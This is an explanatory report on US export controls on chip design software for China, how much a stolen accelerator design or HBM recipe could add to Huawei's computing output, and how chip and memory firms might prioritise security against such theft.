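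In late May 2025, the US Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licenses to sell chip design (EDA) software to China. Since 2022, US controls on this software had mainly covered tools for the newest type of transistor. Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts and told its staff in China to stop sales and services. At the time, China was limiting exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and weapons makers need for magnets. The two governments reached a trade deal in June, and in early July the US lifted the new software restrictions.

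The six-week restrictions hurt the American companies but ended too soon to show whether Chinese designers could manage without American tools. Synopsys had earned about a sixth of its revenue in China. In September it partly blamed the restrictions for weak results, and its share price fell by about a third in a day.

Huawei has gone much longer without access to new American EDA software, which it lost after the US put it on the Entity List in 2019. It has since designed several generations of chips for SMIC. In 2023 Huawei said it had developed tools with Chinese partners for processes of 14nm and older. Outsiders don't know which tools it uses at 7nm. Its experience suggests that a ban slows a strong design team but doesn't stop it.

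Most Chinese chip designers can still license chip design software lawfully, so they have little reason to steal it. A new ban would change that quickly. Restricted companies can try to buy the software through intermediaries. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that had used other names.

China's own suppliers are much smaller. Empyrean, the largest, had revenue of about 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) in 2024, while Synopsys had more than $6 billion.

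### How the value of a stolen design could grow

Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM, and divides the gap into two parts:

**gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM**

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the total gap in computing power is about 200-fold. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold and the gap per gigabyte to widen to 9-fold, for a total gap of about 100-fold. Memory supply therefore accounts for most of the gap in 2026, but the two factors would contribute about equally in 2028.

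Suppose a thief obtained a design that performed 40% better than Huawei's once engineers had adapted it to SMIC's manufacturing process, and Huawei used it in every accelerator. The table applies this assumption to Epoch AI's estimates and scenarios.

| Year and memory supply | Huawei's output in H100s | Added by the stolen design |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | 48,000 |
| 2026, all types and sources of memory | 880,000 | 352,000 |
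| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | 400,000 |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | 11 million | 4.4 million |
| 2030, very rapid growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 4.8–7.2 million |

With Chinese memory alone, the same percentage improvement would be worth about eight times as much in 2028 as in 2026. The increase may not be steady, because the foreign stockpile is due to run out at the end of 2026, which could reduce Huawei's output in 2027. Epoch AI calls the 2028 smuggling scenario implausibly large, so that row shows only how strongly a design's value depends on memory.

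A stolen process recipe would add nothing in the first row, because the extra dies would have no memory. It could still help Huawei make more chips with other types of memory.

A stolen design can't close the whole gap in computing power per gigabyte of memory, because part of it comes from TSMC's denser transistors. Getting more computing power from the same memory also takes more logic in each chip, which Epoch AI warns could make SMIC's wafers the limit again instead of memory.

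The later rows matter more to companies than the first, because a stolen design takes time to use. If a thief took one today, adapting it to SMIC's manufacturing process would probably take at least a year, and making the first chips another eight months. Those chips would appear around August 2028, when chip performance may limit Huawei almost as much as memory. Nvidia will have newer designs by then, but an older one could still be better than Huawei's own.

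### AI that designs chips

OpenAI and Anthropic use AI in chip design, which suggests that Chinese engineers could too, and that would make stolen designs less valuable. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and that engineers had checked that the simplified circuit still worked correctly.

In March 2026, the startup Verkor reported a more ambitious test, in which its AI agent turned a 219-word description of a small processor into a finished layout file in 12 hours without human help. The agent used an academic 7nm design kit, so no factory could make the chip from that file. The task was also easier than designing an accelerator, because the processor was far smaller and used RISC-V, a public instruction set with free software for checking whether a design behaves correctly.

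A company designing an accelerator has to write most of those checks itself. An AI agent can try thousands of circuits, but it needs a reliable way to tell which ones work. A stolen test suite could provide one, so AI may make a victim's tests more valuable while making its RTL less valuable. AI could also help a thief adapt stolen RTL to another factory's design kit.

The overall effect probably depends on how good the thief's engineers already are. Huawei would lose little if it had to rely on AI instead of a stolen design. It has experienced designers, and DeepSeek is helping to shape its future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*. A weaker team might gain more from having both AI and a stolen design, because it could ask an AI model to explain the stolen files.

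### Designs, factories or people?

People who study China's chip industry emphasize different things, which leads to different conclusions about what to protect. Most of them write about competition or export controls, so the implications for theft are inferences.

Liang and Li's argument implies that designs matter little without factories. They have good evidence for 2026, since 15 companies with their own designs are competing for the same wafers. Another design wouldn't add to SMIC's output. But this competition doesn't show what a much better design would be worth to Huawei, which already has a large share of that output.

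Epoch AI's forecast supports the view that designs will matter more as Chinese factories improve. CSIS reports that in February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies toward 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Ren had reason to sound confident in front of Xi, but CSIS takes the prediction seriously and thinks export controls can only slow Huawei and SMIC. However, Huawei's chips may remain behind mainly because of SMIC's transistors, which a stolen design wouldn't improve.

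Others consider know-how and the people who have it most important. SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT is set to challenge DRAM* credits CXMT's rise to technology transfer, the movement of skilled staff and patient state funding. China's EUV prototype, built by former ASML engineers, also supports this view. It best explains past progress in Chinese factories, as long as it also counts the machines and money those people needed to do their work.

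All three views can be right about different years. Factories limit what China can do with designs now, people with know-how are helping to remove that limit, and designs will be worth more once they succeed. A thief who expects this has reason to take designs before the factories are ready.

### Where theft would do most harm, and where it is easiest

The most harmful theft may not be the one most likely to succeed. Several companies may hold copies of an accelerator's design files. A production line would be far more valuable, but nobody can copy one over a network. Much of the know-how behind HBM falls in between, because some of it is in files and some is only in engineers' heads.

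| Asset | How easy is it to steal? | Harm now | Harm around 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator RTL and tests | Fairly easy; copies at more than one company | Low to moderate | Higher |
| HBM stacking know-how | Harder; three main makers, their toolmakers and experienced staff | High | Lower if CXMT learns to do it alone |
| Records of how a foundry raised its 7nm or 5nm yield | Harder; few foundries, but many former staff | Moderate | High if wafers become the main limit |
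| EUV drawings and control software | Hard to collect in full from ASML and its suppliers | Low | Still low; much higher in the 2030s |
| A production line | Almost impossible | – | – |

An example with invented figures shows why both the likelihood of a theft and its harm matter. Suppose a chip design has a 9% chance of leaking each year, and a leak would give China computing power equal to 50,000 H100s. The expected loss is 4,500 H100s a year. If an HBM recipe has only a 2% chance of leaking each year, but a leak would give China the equivalent of 400,000 H100s, the expected loss is 8,000 a year. The recipe is therefore the greater risk, even though the design is more than four times as likely to leak.

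Even then, it may make sense to protect the design first, because a security budget should go where the next dollar prevents the most harm. If spending $10 million halved the risk to the design, it would prevent an expected loss of 2,250. Halving the risk to the recipe would prevent a loss of 4,000, but if that cost $30 million, each $10 million would prevent only about 1,330.

Cheap protections for design files are therefore worth having even while China is short of memory. A chip company can send partners only the blocks they need, store its test suite in fewer places and set alerts for bulk copying. It should most heavily protect chips that are still two or three years from sale, because rivals can't yet buy them and take them apart.

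Memory makers have a harder job because departing engineers can take the most useful secrets in their heads as well as in files. These companies need to check what departing engineers have copied and extend the same protection to subcontractors and toolmakers, which may hold valuable drawings but have small security teams. Foundries should keep guarding their 7nm and 5nm records even after they have newer processes.

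Companies may still spend too little on security, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft. A stolen HBM recipe could let China make hundreds of thousands more accelerators, but the recipe's owner might lose few sales, especially if export controls already keep it out of the Chinese market. Governments that want to limit China's computing power therefore have reason to help pay for security at memory makers and their smaller suppliers.
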